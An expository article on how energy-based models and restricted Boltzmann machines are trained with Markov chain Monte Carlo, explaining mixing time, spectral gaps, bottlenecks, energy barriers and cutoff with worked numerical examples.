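# Mixing time and what models trained by Markov chain Monte Carlo learn

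## How a model is trained with samples from a Markov chain

Energy-based models are statistical models used in both machine learning and statistical physics. Such a model assigns an energy $E(x)$ to every possible configuration $x$ of the data (an image, a protein sequence, a row of switches), and configurations with lower energy are more probable. Training compares averages over the data with averages over samples from the model, and adjusts the energy function until the model's probabilities resemble the frequencies in the dataset. Nobody knows how to draw those samples directly from a large model, so programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the configurations that, given enough steps, visits each one in proportion to its probability under the model. Most training runs stop the walk before it has taken that many steps.

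### Markov chains, equilibrium and detailed balance

A Markov chain moves at random from state to state, and the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B, and moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3. If it starts in B, the probability of finding it in A is 0.3 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.588 after three. If it starts in A, the probability is 0.9, 0.84 and 0.804 after the same numbers of steps. Both sequences approach 0.75. The distribution with 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B is the chain's equilibrium distribution, which another step leaves unchanged. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to equilibrium by 0.6. The chain's spectral gap is one minus this factor, or 0.4. It governs the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the chain is close to equilibrium from any start.

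At equilibrium, 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 of the probability flows from A to B at each step, and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 flows back. When the flows between every pair of states cancel like this, the chain satisfies detailed balance, and the distribution stays the same.

MCMC starts from the desired distribution and chooses moves that satisfy detailed balance with respect to it. The general method is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, from which most exact samplers for energy-based models derive, according to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026). The algorithm proposes a change of configuration. If the proposals are symmetric, it accepts any change that lowers the energy, and accepts a change that raises the energy by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta}$.

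If the algorithm always proposes the other of the two states above, it always moves from B to A and moves from A to B with probability 1/3. The equilibrium is still 0.75 and 0.25, but the distance to it now shrinks to a third of its previous value at each step. The speed therefore depends on the sampler as well as the distribution, and one correct sampler can need far more steps than another for the same model.

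### The energy and its normalizing constant

An energy-based model with parameters $\theta$ assigns the probability

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_x e^{-E_\theta(x)},$$

where the sum (an integral, for continuous data) runs over every configuration. $Z$, the normalizing constant or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The energy itself can be almost anything, from a short formula to a deep neural network, and this freedom is much of the appeal.

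$Z$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every configuration. With $n$ binary variables the sum has $2^n$ terms, about a billion for 30 variables and about a trillion for 40. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and therefore about $10^{236}$ configurations. Past a few dozen variables, enumeration is infeasible unless the energy has some special structure. Ratios of probabilities are still easy to compute because $Z$ cancels, which is why Metropolis-Hastings works. But without such structure, we can't compute the probability of a single configuration or the likelihood that training is supposed to maximize.

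### The gradient is a difference of two averages

Maximum-likelihood training looks for the parameters that make the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the dataset as large as possible, by repeatedly moving the parameters a little way up the gradient. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, go through the derivation line by line, and it is short. From the definition,

$$\log p_\theta(x) = -E_\theta(x) - \log Z_\theta .$$

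The first term is easy to differentiate. For the second, the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial \log Z_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum_x e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,\frac{\partial E_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial E_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The right-hand side is the average of $\partial E/\partial\theta_i$ under the model's own distribution. Averaging over the dataset then gives the gradient of the log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$:

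$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = \left\langle \frac{\partial E_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\rangle_{\text{model}} - \left\langle \frac{\partial E_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\rangle_{\text{data}} .$$

$Z$ has dropped out, leaving an average that samples can estimate. In *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023) call the averages of the energy's derivatives generalized moments. The gradient is zero exactly when the model's generalized moments equal those of the data.

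The simplest case is a single binary variable with energy $E(x) = -bx$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $-x$, so the gradient is the average of $x$ in the data minus its average in the model. If the variable equals 1 in 80% of the data, training stops when $e^b/(1+e^b) = 0.8$, which gives $b = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

Agoritsas and colleagues point out that when the energy is linear in its parameters, as it is here, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ is minus the covariance matrix of the moments. Every local maximum of the log-likelihood is therefore a global maximum. If training such a model with small enough steps still goes wrong, the cause is probably the estimate of the model average.

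### Boltzmann machines and restricted Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine is an energy-based model of binary variables that interact in pairs:

$$E(x) = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,x_i x_j - \sum_i b_i x_i .$$

A positive coupling $w_{ij}$ favours configurations in which $x_i$ and $x_j$ are both 1, and a positive bias $b_i$ favours $x_i = 1$. The gradient for a coupling is the data average of $x_i x_j$ minus the model average of $x_i x_j$. When every variable represents data, training therefore matches only the means and pairwise correlations of the data.

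The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) goes further by adding hidden units $h_a$, variables with no counterpart in the data, to the visible units $v_i$ that hold the data. Couplings run only between the two layers. In the notation of Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, the energy is

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_a c_a h_a - \sum_i b_i v_i - \sum_{i,a} w_{ia}\,v_i h_a ,$$

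and the gradient for a weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ia}} = \langle v_i h_a \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_a \rangle_{\text{model}} .$$

The data average can be computed without a Markov chain because, given a visible configuration $v$, the hidden units are independent of one another. Each equals 1 with probability $\sigma(c_a + \sum_i v_i w_{ia})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One pass through the dataset therefore gives the first term exactly, and only the second term is hard to compute.

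The two-layer structure makes $Z$ a little easier to compute, because one can sum out the larger layer in closed form and enumerate only the smaller one. The number of terms is then the smaller of $2^D$ and $2^N$ for layers of $D$ and $N$ units (*On Training Deep Boltzmann Machines*, 2012). $Z$ is therefore computable for an RBM with 20 hidden units, however large its images are, but not for one with 500. An efficient algorithm for the general case seems unlikely, because both sampling and approximating $Z$ are NP-hard for negatively weighted RBMs beyond a critical strength, as Feng, Guo and Yang (2026) recall in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines*.

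### One step of the sampler

The standard sampler for an RBM is block Gibbs sampling. Gibbs sampling redraws one variable, or a block of them, from its exact distribution given all the others. In an RBM a whole layer can be one block, so a step consists of two moves:

1. Given the current $v$, draw every hidden unit at once, with $h_a = 1$ with probability $\sigma(c_a + \sum_i v_i w_{ia})$.
2. Given the new $h$, draw every visible unit at once, with $v_i = 1$ with probability $\sigma(b_i + \sum_a w_{ia} h_a)$.

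At equilibrium, the probability flow from $v$ to $v'$ through a given $h$ is $p(v,h)\,p(v',h)/p(h)$. This expression is symmetric in $v$ and $v'$, so the chain on the visible units satisfies detailed balance. A general Boltzmann machine has couplings inside every group of variables, so it usually has to update the variables one at a time.

Slow mixing can occur even in an RBM with one visible and one hidden unit. If the weight is $w$ and both biases are $-w/2$, the configurations (0,0) and (1,1) have energy 0 and the two mixed ones have energy $w/2$. By symmetry, the visible unit is 1 exactly half of the time at equilibrium, whatever $w$ is. A Gibbs step flips it with probability $2\sigma(w/2)\,(1-\sigma(w/2))$, which is 0.21 at $w = 4$ and 0.005 at $w = 12$. The unit therefore flips about every five steps at the smaller weight and about every two hundred at the larger. The two low-energy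 configurations are modes, which are regions of high probability separated by regions of low probability. A larger weight makes the mixed configurations less probable, so the chain moves between the modes less often.

For continuous data such as colour images, the common choice is Langevin dynamics, which uses the slope of the energy. One step is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi ,$$

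with a step size $\eta$ and fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ of unit variance in each coordinate. The first correction pushes $x$ downhill and the noise keeps it from settling at the bottom. $Z$ plays no part, because it does not depend on $x$.

Unlike Gibbs sampling, this update is exact only as $\eta$ goes to zero. The distribution with energy $E(x) = x^2/2$ has variance 1, but a step size of 0.1 gives a long-run variance of about 1.05. Adding a Metropolis-Hastings acceptance test removes the error, though Dai and Du note that many training methods omit the test and run the plain update for a fixed number of steps.

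### Stopping after k steps

To update the parameters of an RBM once, the program takes a small batch of data and computes the data average of $v_i h_a$. It then runs $R$ Markov chains in parallel for $k$ steps each at the current parameters, and averages $v_i h_a$ over their last states. It subtracts the second average from the first and changes each weight by a small multiple of the difference. The update changes the model's equilibrium distribution, so the chains have to be run again for the next one.

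Long chains require so much computation because training repeats them at every update. A training run with 100,000 updates takes a million Gibbs steps per chain at $k = 10$ and a billion at $k = 10{,}000$. In *Fast Training and Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024) call it "impractical, slow and tedious" to ensure equilibrium at every update. Decelle and colleagues report that $k$ is typically of order ten in the literature. With so few steps, a chain's starting state matters a great deal, and there are three usual choices.

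Contrastive divergence (CD-$k$) starts each chain at a data point from the current batch. Hinton (2002) proposed it in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* to avoid computing the derivatives of the normalizing term. The idea is that the data should look like equilibrium samples of a well-trained model, so a chain that starts there is already close to equilibrium. Decelle and colleagues point out that this is false early in training, because the typical samples of a poorly trained model are far from the data. They also found it surprising that people still used CD with small $k$. According to *Sample-based training of quantum generative models* (2025), CD remains the primary heuristic for RBMs.

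Persistent contrastive divergence (PCD-$k$) starts each chain where it ended at the previous update and runs it for $k$ more steps under the new parameters. If the parameters change little over one mixing time, the chains can stay near equilibrium even as the equilibrium shifts, and the short runs add up to one long one. Song and Kingma describe a variant that stores many past states in a replay buffer and starts each new chain from a randomly chosen one.

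Random-start training, which Decelle and colleagues write as Rdm-$k$, starts every chain from noise at every update. They say that RBM practitioners avoided it because the chains must find the model's modes from scratch each time. Some researchers do use it with neural-network energies and Langevin steps. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), Nijkamp and colleagues deliberately used short chains from noise, then discarded the learned energy and kept the short-run sampler as the product of training.

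All three recipes replace the model average in the gradient formula with an average over chains that have not converged. In the two-unit RBM with $w = 12$, the visible unit is on with probability 0.5 under the model, but after ten Gibbs steps that probability is 0.95 for a chain started at $v = 1$ and 0.05 for one started at $v = 0$. Starting the chains with a fair coin flip would also give 0.5, but only because the coin has the same probability as the model. Starting them at data in which the unit is on 80% of the time would give 0.77, and the gradient for the visible bias would be 0.03 instead of 0.3. How large must the number of steps $k$ be for the trained model to reproduce the statistics of its data?

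## Theorems on how fast a chain approaches equilibrium

The number of steps that training needs depends on how fast the sampler converges when the model stays fixed. For reversible chains, meaning those that satisfy detailed balance, linear algebra shows that the distribution after $t$ steps equals the equilibrium distribution plus a sum of terms, each of which shrinks by its own constant factor at every step. The term that shrinks most slowly sets the time scale. How many multiples of that time scale the chain needs depends on the starting state, the number of variables and the statistic of interest.

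### Distance from equilibrium

Write $P(x,y)$ for the probability that one step takes the chain from $x$ to $y$, $P^t(x,y)$ for the same probability over $t$ steps, and $\pi$ for the equilibrium distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$\|\mu-\nu\| = \tfrac12\sum_x |\mu(x)-\nu(x)| .$$

Total variation distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no configuration in common. Levin and Peres, in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, define it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the distance is 0.01, the two averages of any statistic with values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.01. The products $v_i h_a$ in an RBM are such statistics, so a small total variation distance guarantees a small error in every component of the gradient. The converse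 fails because two distributions can agree closely on a few averages and still be far apart.

A chain's distance from equilibrium after $t$ steps depends on where it started. Let $d(t)$ be this distance for the worst possible start. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest $t$ for which $d(t)\le\varepsilon$, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ without an argument means $\varepsilon = 1/4$. The choice of 1/4 is arbitrary but matters little, because Levin and Peres prove that $d$ is at most $2^{-\ell}$ after $\ell$ mixing times. Ten mixing times therefore bring it below 0.001.

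### The expansion in eigenvectors

For a statistic $f$, let $(Pf)(x)=\sum_y P(x,y)f(y)$ be the expected value of $f$ one step after the chain is at $x$. An eigenvector of $P$ is a function $f_j$ that $P$ only rescales, so $Pf_j=\lambda_j f_j$. Detailed balance means that the flow $\pi(x)P(x,y)$ is symmetric in $x$ and $y$. Dividing the flow by $\sqrt{\pi(x)\pi(y)}$ gives another symmetric matrix, which therefore has a full set of eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Dividing each of these eigenvectors by $\sqrt{\pi(x)}$ gives an eigenvector of $P$ with the same eigenvalue. We can choose the eigenvectors of $P$ so that the average of $f_i f_j$ under $\pi$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise.

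One eigenvector is the constant function 1, with eigenvalue 1. If the chain can reach every configuration from every other and is not periodic, all the other eigenvalues lie strictly between $-1$ and 1.

Now take the function that equals 1 at a single configuration $y$ and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value $t$ steps after a start at $x$ is $P^t(x,y)$. Its component along $f_j$ is $\pi(y)f_j(y)$, and every step multiplies that component by $\lambda_j$. Adding up the components gives

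$$P^t(x,y)=\pi(y)\Big[1+\sum_{j\ge2} f_j(x)\,f_j(y)\,\lambda_j^{\,t}\Big].$$

The 1 in the brackets gives the equilibrium distribution, and every other term is a departure from it. The starting configuration $x$ affects only the initial size of each departure, through $f_j(x)$. Each departure then shrinks as $\lambda_j^t$. After ten steps, a departure with eigenvalue 0.5 has shrunk to about a thousandth of its initial size, while one with eigenvalue 0.999 is still at 99%.

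Let $\lambda_*$ be the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than the leading 1. The spectral gap is $\gamma=1-\lambda_*$ and the relaxation time is $t_{\text{rel}}=1/\gamma$. Levin and Peres call $\gamma$ the absolute spectral gap and use "spectral gap" for 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue. The two differ only if some negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than the second-largest eigenvalue. Block Gibbs sampling of an RBM has no negative eigenvalues, because a step from $v$ to $h$ and back to $v$ is the product of an operator and its transpose.

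For a small model, one can compute the transition matrix's eigenvalues numerically and deduce how many steps are enough, as the undergraduate textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) suggests. This is easy for an RBM with ten visible units, whose matrix has 1,024 rows. With 784 visible units the matrix has $2^{784}$ rows, so one has to bound the spectral gap without constructing the matrix.

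### A chain with two modes

Suppose a chain has two states, each representing a whole mode, and switches from either state to the other with probability 0.0005 per step. At equilibrium, each state has probability 1/2. The second eigenvalue is $1-0.0005-0.0005=0.999$, so the gap is 0.001 and the relaxation time is 1,000 steps. A chain that starts in one mode is at distance $\tfrac12\times0.999^t$ from equilibrium after $t$ steps.

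| Steps | Probability of being in the other mode | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.452 |
| 693 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.184 |
| 3,000 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

A symmetric two-state chain that switches state with probability 0.0005 per step has a mixing time of 693 steps. Ten steps, a typical number in training, reduce the initial distance from equilibrium by 1%. The RBM with one visible and one hidden unit from the previous section has this switching probability when its weight is about 16.6.

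Real modes contain many configurations, and the chain usually moves among them much faster than it moves between modes. We can model this by adding a second binary variable to the state, a detail such as the slant of a handwritten digit, which flips with probability 0.25 at each step independently of the mode. On its own, the detail has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The eigenvalues of the combined chain are the products of these with the mode's eigenvalues, 1 and 0.999, which gives 1, 0.999, 0.5 and 0.4995. After ten steps, the terms that involve the detail have shrunk to about a thousandth of their initial size, so the slant has nearly its equilibrium distribution. The mode term has barely shrunk, so someone who watched only the slant would wrongly conclude that the chain had converged.

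### Bounds on the mixing time from the gap

For every reversible chain that has a unique equilibrium and no periodic cycle, Levin and Peres prove that

$$(t_{\text{rel}}-1)\,\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\;\le\; t_{\text{mix}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\; t_{\text{rel}}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\pi_{\min}},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the equilibrium probability of the least probable configuration. For the two-state chain with $\varepsilon=1/4$, the lower bound is 692.5 steps and the upper bound 2,079. The true value of 693 is almost exactly at the lower bound.

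The proof of the lower bound needs only one eigenvector $f$, whose eigenvalue $\lambda$ has absolute value $\lambda_*$. The chain starts at the configuration $x$ where $|f|$ is largest. The average of $f$ is 0 at equilibrium and $\lambda^t f(x)$ after $t$ steps. The averages of $f$ under two distributions at distance $d$ differ by at most $2d\,|f(x)|$. Hence $\lambda_*^t\le 2d(t)$, and solving for $t$ gives the bound.

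The upper bound has to account for all the terms together. The squares $f_j(x)^2$ sum to $1/\pi(x)$ over all eigenvectors, so a chain that starts at a very improbable configuration starts with very large departures from equilibrium. Treating every departure as if it decayed at the slowest rate gives $d(t)\le\lambda_*^t/(2\sqrt{\pi_{\min}})$.

The upper bound is very pessimistic in high dimension. Among the $2^{784}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, at least one has probability $2^{-784}$ or less, so $\log(1/\pi_{\min})$ is at least 543. If the relaxation time is 1,000 steps, the theorem allows any mixing time from 692 to about 545,000 steps. A trained model's distribution is far from uniform, so its $\pi_{\min}$ is smaller and the range is wider. *General mixing time bounds for finite Markov chains* (2013) describes the upper bound as useful only for chains whose $\pi_{\min}$ is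 "reasonably far from zero".

The theorem's upper bound is loose for a Boltzmann machine with 784 units and no couplings or biases. A Gibbs step picks one unit at random and replaces it with a fair coin flip. Levin and Peres show that the eigenvalues of this chain are $1-j/784$ for $j$ from 0 to 784, so the relaxation time is 784 steps. The theorem gives an upper bound of about 427,000 steps, but a sum over all the eigenvalues proves that 3,200 are enough. The gap arises because the general proof treats all $2^{784}$ eigenvectors as if they had the largest eigenvalue below 1, when only 784 of them do.

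Rabinovich, Ramdas and colleagues (2016), in *Function-Specific Mixing Times and Concentration Away from Equilibrium*, suspect that the $\pi_{\min}$ term is an artifact of working with eigenvalues, and perhaps only of the method of proof. Tracking the relative entropy $\sum_x\mu(x)\log(\mu(x)/\pi(x))$ instead of squared departures avoids most of this term. For a chain that starts at a single configuration $x$, the relative entropy is $\log(1/\pi(x))$, which is far smaller than $1/\pi(x)$. If every step multiplies the relative entropy by at most $1-\rho$, the required number of steps grows only with $\log\log(1/\pi_{\min})$. In the machine without couplings, $\rho$ is 1/784 and the argument gives about 6,600 steps, roughly twice what the full list of eigenvalues gives. *Spectral Independence and Local-to-Global Techniques for Optimal Mixing of Markov Chains* (2023) uses the decay rate of relative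 entropy, through the modified log-Sobolev constant, to get optimal upper bounds on the mixing time, where variance gives them only for the relaxation time. This approach requires a proven value of $\rho$ for the model in question, and nobody has one for a trained network.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a set of configurations that the chain rarely leaves. For a set $S$ with equilibrium probability at most 1/2, the bottleneck ratio, or conductance, is

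$$\Phi(S)=\frac{\sum_{x\in S,\;y\notin S}\pi(x)P(x,y)}{\pi(S)},$$

the probability that a chain which is in $S$ at equilibrium leaves it at the next step. The conductance of the whole chain, $\Phi_*$, is the smallest value over all such sets. Levin and Peres prove that

$$t_{\text{mix}}\ge\frac{1}{4\Phi_*}.$$

The proof starts the chain from the equilibrium distribution restricted to $S$. At most a fraction $\Phi(S)$ of the probability can leave $S$ at each step, so at least $1-t\,\Phi(S)$ is still there after $t$ steps. At equilibrium $S$ holds at most half. The distance from equilibrium is therefore at least $1/2-t\,\Phi(S)$, which is above 1/4 as long as $t$ is below $1/(4\Phi(S))$. In the two-state chain $\Phi_*$ is 0.0005, so the bound is 500 steps, and the true mixing time is 693.

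Finding one bad set is enough to prove that a chain is slow. Proving that it is fast means ruling out every bad set, and even then the guarantee is weaker. The Cheeger bounds, which Levin and Peres credit to Sinclair and Jerrum and to Lawler and Sokal, are

$$\frac{\Phi_*^2}{2}\le 1-\lambda_2\le 2\Phi_* ,$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue. The right-hand inequality is the easier one. The quantity $1-\lambda_2$ is the smallest value, over all non-constant statistics $f$, of half the mean squared change of $f$ in one equilibrium step divided by the variance of $f$. Any particular $f$ therefore gives an upper bound, and the function that distinguishes $S$ from everything else gives $2\Phi(S)$ or less.

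A chain on a ring of 1,000 equally probable configurations shows that the square on the left-hand side is unavoidable. At each step, the chain stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours. The worst set is half of the ring, and $\Phi_*$ is 0.001. A two-state chain with this conductance has a relaxation time of 500 steps, but the ring's is about 101,000. Although the ring has no barrier, the chain is slow because a random walk needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the distance it has to cover. Sampling from an energy-based model with a wide flat region of low energy is slow for the same reason.

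The same bottleneck argument gives an exponential lower bound for one family of Boltzmann machines. Take $n$ units, give every pair the coupling $4\alpha/n$, and choose the biases so that switching every unit over leaves the energy unchanged. Physicists call this the Ising model on the complete graph. Levin and Peres analyse the Gibbs sampler that redraws one unit at a time. For $\alpha<1$ they prove that

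$$t_{\text{mix}}(\varepsilon)\le \left\lceil\frac{n(\log n+\log(1/\varepsilon))}{1-\alpha}\right\rceil ,$$

which at $\alpha=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$ is about 1,200 steps for 100 units and 2,700 for 200. For $\alpha>1$ they prove that the mixing time is at least a constant times $e^{r n}$, where $r>0$ depends on $\alpha$.

With $\alpha=1.5$, the two most probable configurations have every unit on or every unit off. Configurations with a small share of units flipped are far more numerous, though, so the most probable share of units that are on is about 7% or about 93%. The sampler changes one unit at a time, so to get from one of these levels to the other it must pass through configurations with half of the units on. There are vastly more of those, but each is so improbable that their combined probability, relative to that of the 7% level, falls roughly as $e^{-0.115n}$, which is about $10^{-5}$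 for 100 units and $10^{-10}$ for 200. With slightly weaker couplings the sampler needs a few thousand steps, but here it never crosses in practice.

### Why barriers cost exponential time

The energy barrier between two modes is how much the energy must rise along the easiest path from one to the other. In the RBM with one visible and one hidden unit, the barrier is $w/2$, the energy of the mixed configurations. The relaxation time is 2.4 steps for a barrier of 2, about 101 for a barrier of 6 and about 40,700 for a barrier of 12. Once the barrier is more than a few units high, each extra unit multiplies the relaxation time by about $e$.

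The exponential comes from how the model defines probability. A configuration whose energy is $B$ above the bottom of a mode has $e^{-B}$ times the probability of the bottom. A chain with local moves can leave the mode only through such configurations, so at equilibrium it leaves at a rate no greater than their total probability. The conductance is therefore at most about $e^{-B}$ times the number of configurations at the top of the barrier, and the bottleneck bound gives a mixing time of at least order $e^{B}$ divided by that number. Many routes over the barrier can shorten this time, but in the fully connected machine above even an enormous number of them was not enough to make mixing fast.

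This reasoning applies to moves that have to pass through the low-probability states between modes. The Metropolis-Hastings chain in the previous section always proposed the other of its two states, so it jumped between them without visiting any state in between. Conductance depends on both the sampler and the model, so a move that lands directly in another mode can remove a bottleneck.

Such a move requires knowing where the other mode is, and finding it can be the hard part. *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* (2025) cites a result for a family of multimodal distributions in which no algorithm gets within a constant total variation distance of the target unless it evaluates the density or its gradient exponentially many times. For a model in that family, changing the sampler does not help unless the new sampler is given the locations of the modes.

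### The same quantities for Langevin dynamics

As the step size $\eta$ goes to zero, Langevin dynamics becomes a process in continuous time, and each step advances the time by $\eta$. A continuous process has no transition matrix with a finite list of eigenvalues, but the description of the gap as a minimum over statistics carries over. The mean squared change of $f$ becomes the mean squared length of its gradient. The Poincaré constant is the largest $\rho$ for which

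$$\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(f)\le \mathbb{E}_\pi\|\nabla f\|^2$$

holds for every smooth $f$. It is the spectral gap of the process, and $1/\rho$ is the relaxation time. (Some authors use the name for $1/\rho$ instead.) For a Gaussian with variance $s^2$ in every coordinate, $\rho$ is $1/s^2$ whatever the dimension.

The log-Sobolev constant does the same for relative entropy. It is the largest $\alpha$ for which

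$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2\log f^2]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]\right)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\nabla f\|^2$$

for every smooth $f$. The relative entropy of the chain's distribution then falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha t}$. The advantage over the Poincaré constant is the one that entropy had for discrete chains. Relative entropy at the start typically grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the time to remove it grows with the logarithm of that number. The price is that $\alpha$ is never larger than $\rho$, and for some distributions with heavy tails it is zero while $\rho$ is not.

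*Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape* (2012) treats Langevin diffusion at low temperature, where the barriers are high compared with the noise. The mean time to leave one minimum for another grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between them (Arrhenius' law). The Eyring-Kramers formula adds the factor in front of the exponential, and the paper proves such a formula for both the Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev constants.

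In one dimension and at temperature 1, the mean time to get from a minimum $m$ over a barrier top $s$ to the next minimum is approximately

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{E''(m)\,|E''(s)|}}\;e^{E(s)-E(m)} .$$

For the double well $E(x)=h(x^2-1)^2$, with minima at $\pm1$ and a barrier of height $h$ at 0, this time is $1.11\,e^h/h$. With a step size of 0.001, that is about 33,000 steps for a barrier of height 5 and about 2.4 million for a barrier of height 10.

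Any model that closely fits data with well-separated clusters must have high energy barriers between them. *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (2024) gives the example of two well-separated Gaussians, whose Langevin mixing time is exponential in their separation. If both have variance 1 and equal weight, the energy halfway between them is 3.8 above the minima when the centres are 6 apart, and 11.8 when they are 10 apart.

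### Starts that avoid the slow eigenvector

The mixing time is a worst case over starting configurations. If a chain starts from a distribution $\mu$ rather than a fixed configuration $x$, the average of $f_j$ under $\mu$ replaces $f_j(x)$ in the expansion. If that average is zero, the $j$th term vanishes, however slowly it would otherwise decay.

In the two-state chain, the slow eigenvector is $+1$ on one mode and $-1$ on the other. If half of the chains start in each mode, the population is at equilibrium from step 0, although each chain switches modes only once in 2,000 steps on average. If 60% start in one mode, the distance from equilibrium is 0.1 initially and 0.099 after ten steps. This population is already mixed by the 1/4 criterion, but the remaining error will take thousands of steps to disappear. That error is entirely in the relative weights of the modes.

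A warm start is one that is already reasonably close to equilibrium. *Dimension-free Relaxation Times of Informed MCMC Samplers on Discrete Spaces* (2024) proves that a Metropolis-Hastings chain converges fast from a warm start, even on a distribution with several modes, if some region contains a single mode and little of the probability lies outside it. The speed then depends on the spectral gap restricted to that region. If a second mode of equal weight lies outside the region, the restricted gap describes convergence within the first mode but not how long the chain takes to reach the second. Contrastive divergence relies on warm starts when it begins its chains at data points.

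### Statistics that converge sooner

Training needs only the averages of particular statistics, not the whole distribution. Rabinovich and colleagues define the mixing time of a single statistic $f$ as the number of steps after which its expected value is within a given tolerance of the equilibrium average, from every starting state. If $f$ does not overlap an eigenvector $f_j$ (the average of $f f_j$ under $\pi$ is zero), the corresponding eigenvalue does not affect this mixing time. The relevant gap for $f$ is 1 minus the largest absolute eigenvalue among the eigenvectors it overlaps.

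In the chain with a mode and a detail, the average of the detail is off by $\tfrac12\times0.5^t$ after $t$ steps. After ten steps this error is 0.0005, while the average of the mode is still off by 0.495. The total variation distance is also about 0.495, because it measures the error in the worst statistic. An RBM has one moment for every weight, so a short chain may estimate some components of the gradient accurately and others very poorly.

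Rabinovich and colleagues point out that a small change to a statistic can break the condition of exactly zero overlap. If we add 0.01 times the mode to the detail, the slow eigenvalue formally governs the new statistic, but the error after ten steps is still only about 0.005. They therefore prove a finer bound that separates slow eigenvectors with small overlap from all the others, and they report that in practice a statistic often has the same gap as the chain but a far shorter mixing time. They also prove that the average of $f$ along one long chain concentrates around the right value at a rate set by the mixing time of $f$. A run of $N$ steps gives about as much information as $N$ divided by that time in independent samples, even if the chain as a whole has not mixed.

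This helps when estimating a mean or a variance. In multimodal models, however, users often care about statistics that differ between modes, such as the fraction of samples that show each digit, and these overlap the slow eigenvector by construction.

### Cutoff

The two-state chain approaches equilibrium gradually, but in many chains with a large number of variables, the distance to equilibrium stays near its maximum for a long time and then falls to almost nothing in a comparatively short interval. Salez (2025), in *Modern aspects of Markov chains*, traces the discovery of this cutoff phenomenon to the study of card shuffling four decades ago. According to Levin and Peres, if each move puts the top card in a random place, the drop happens after about $n\log n$ moves for $n$ cards, or about 205 for a full deck.

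The Boltzmann machine without couplings has a cutoff at $\tfrac12 n\log n$ steps, where the distance to equilibrium drops over a number of steps proportional to $n$. For 784 units, the centre of the drop is at about 2,600 steps, while the relaxation time is 784 steps. Starting with every unit on, the distance is still above 0.999 after 784 steps, about 0.83 after 1,830 and about 0.15 after 3,400. The drop is still fairly wide at this size because the ratio of its width to its position shrinks only as $1/\log n$.

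The spectral gap alone is not enough to tell whether a cutoff occurs. Levin and Peres show that a cutoff requires the ratio of mixing time to relaxation time to grow without limit as the chains get larger, and they give an example where the ratio does this without a cutoff. Salez calls finding general conditions for cutoff one of the biggest open challenges in the subject. A model whose slowest process is crossing a single barrier should behave like the two-state chain, where the ratio stays near 0.7 and the decay is gradual.

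Total variation distance is also a strict criterion for models with many variables, because hundreds of small errors in the same direction make two distributions easy to tell apart. After 2,612 steps, the machine without couplings is still 0.38 away from equilibrium, but the average of each unit is wrong by only 0.018. A gradient that consists of such averages is therefore much more accurate than the distance suggests.

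### Three times with one name

Some machine-learning papers use "mixing time" for the relaxation time, and others use it for the autocorrelation time, the number of steps over which a measured quantity forgets its earlier value in a chain at equilibrium. The three are related. For a reversible chain and a statistic with components $a_j$ along the eigenvectors, the correlation between its values $t$ steps apart is

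$$\frac{\sum_{j\ge2}a_j^2\lambda_j^t}{\sum_{j\ge2}a_j^2}.$$

The relaxation time therefore limits how long any statistic can stay correlated, and a statistic that overlaps only fast-decaying eigenvectors decorrelates much sooner. *Spectral gap of nonreversible Markov chains* (2023) shows that this link between relaxation and decorrelation fails for chains without detailed balance. This matters for an RBM because the chain on the pair $(v,h)$ that redraws the two layers in turn is not reversible. The chain on $v$ alone is reversible, so the theorems above apply to it.

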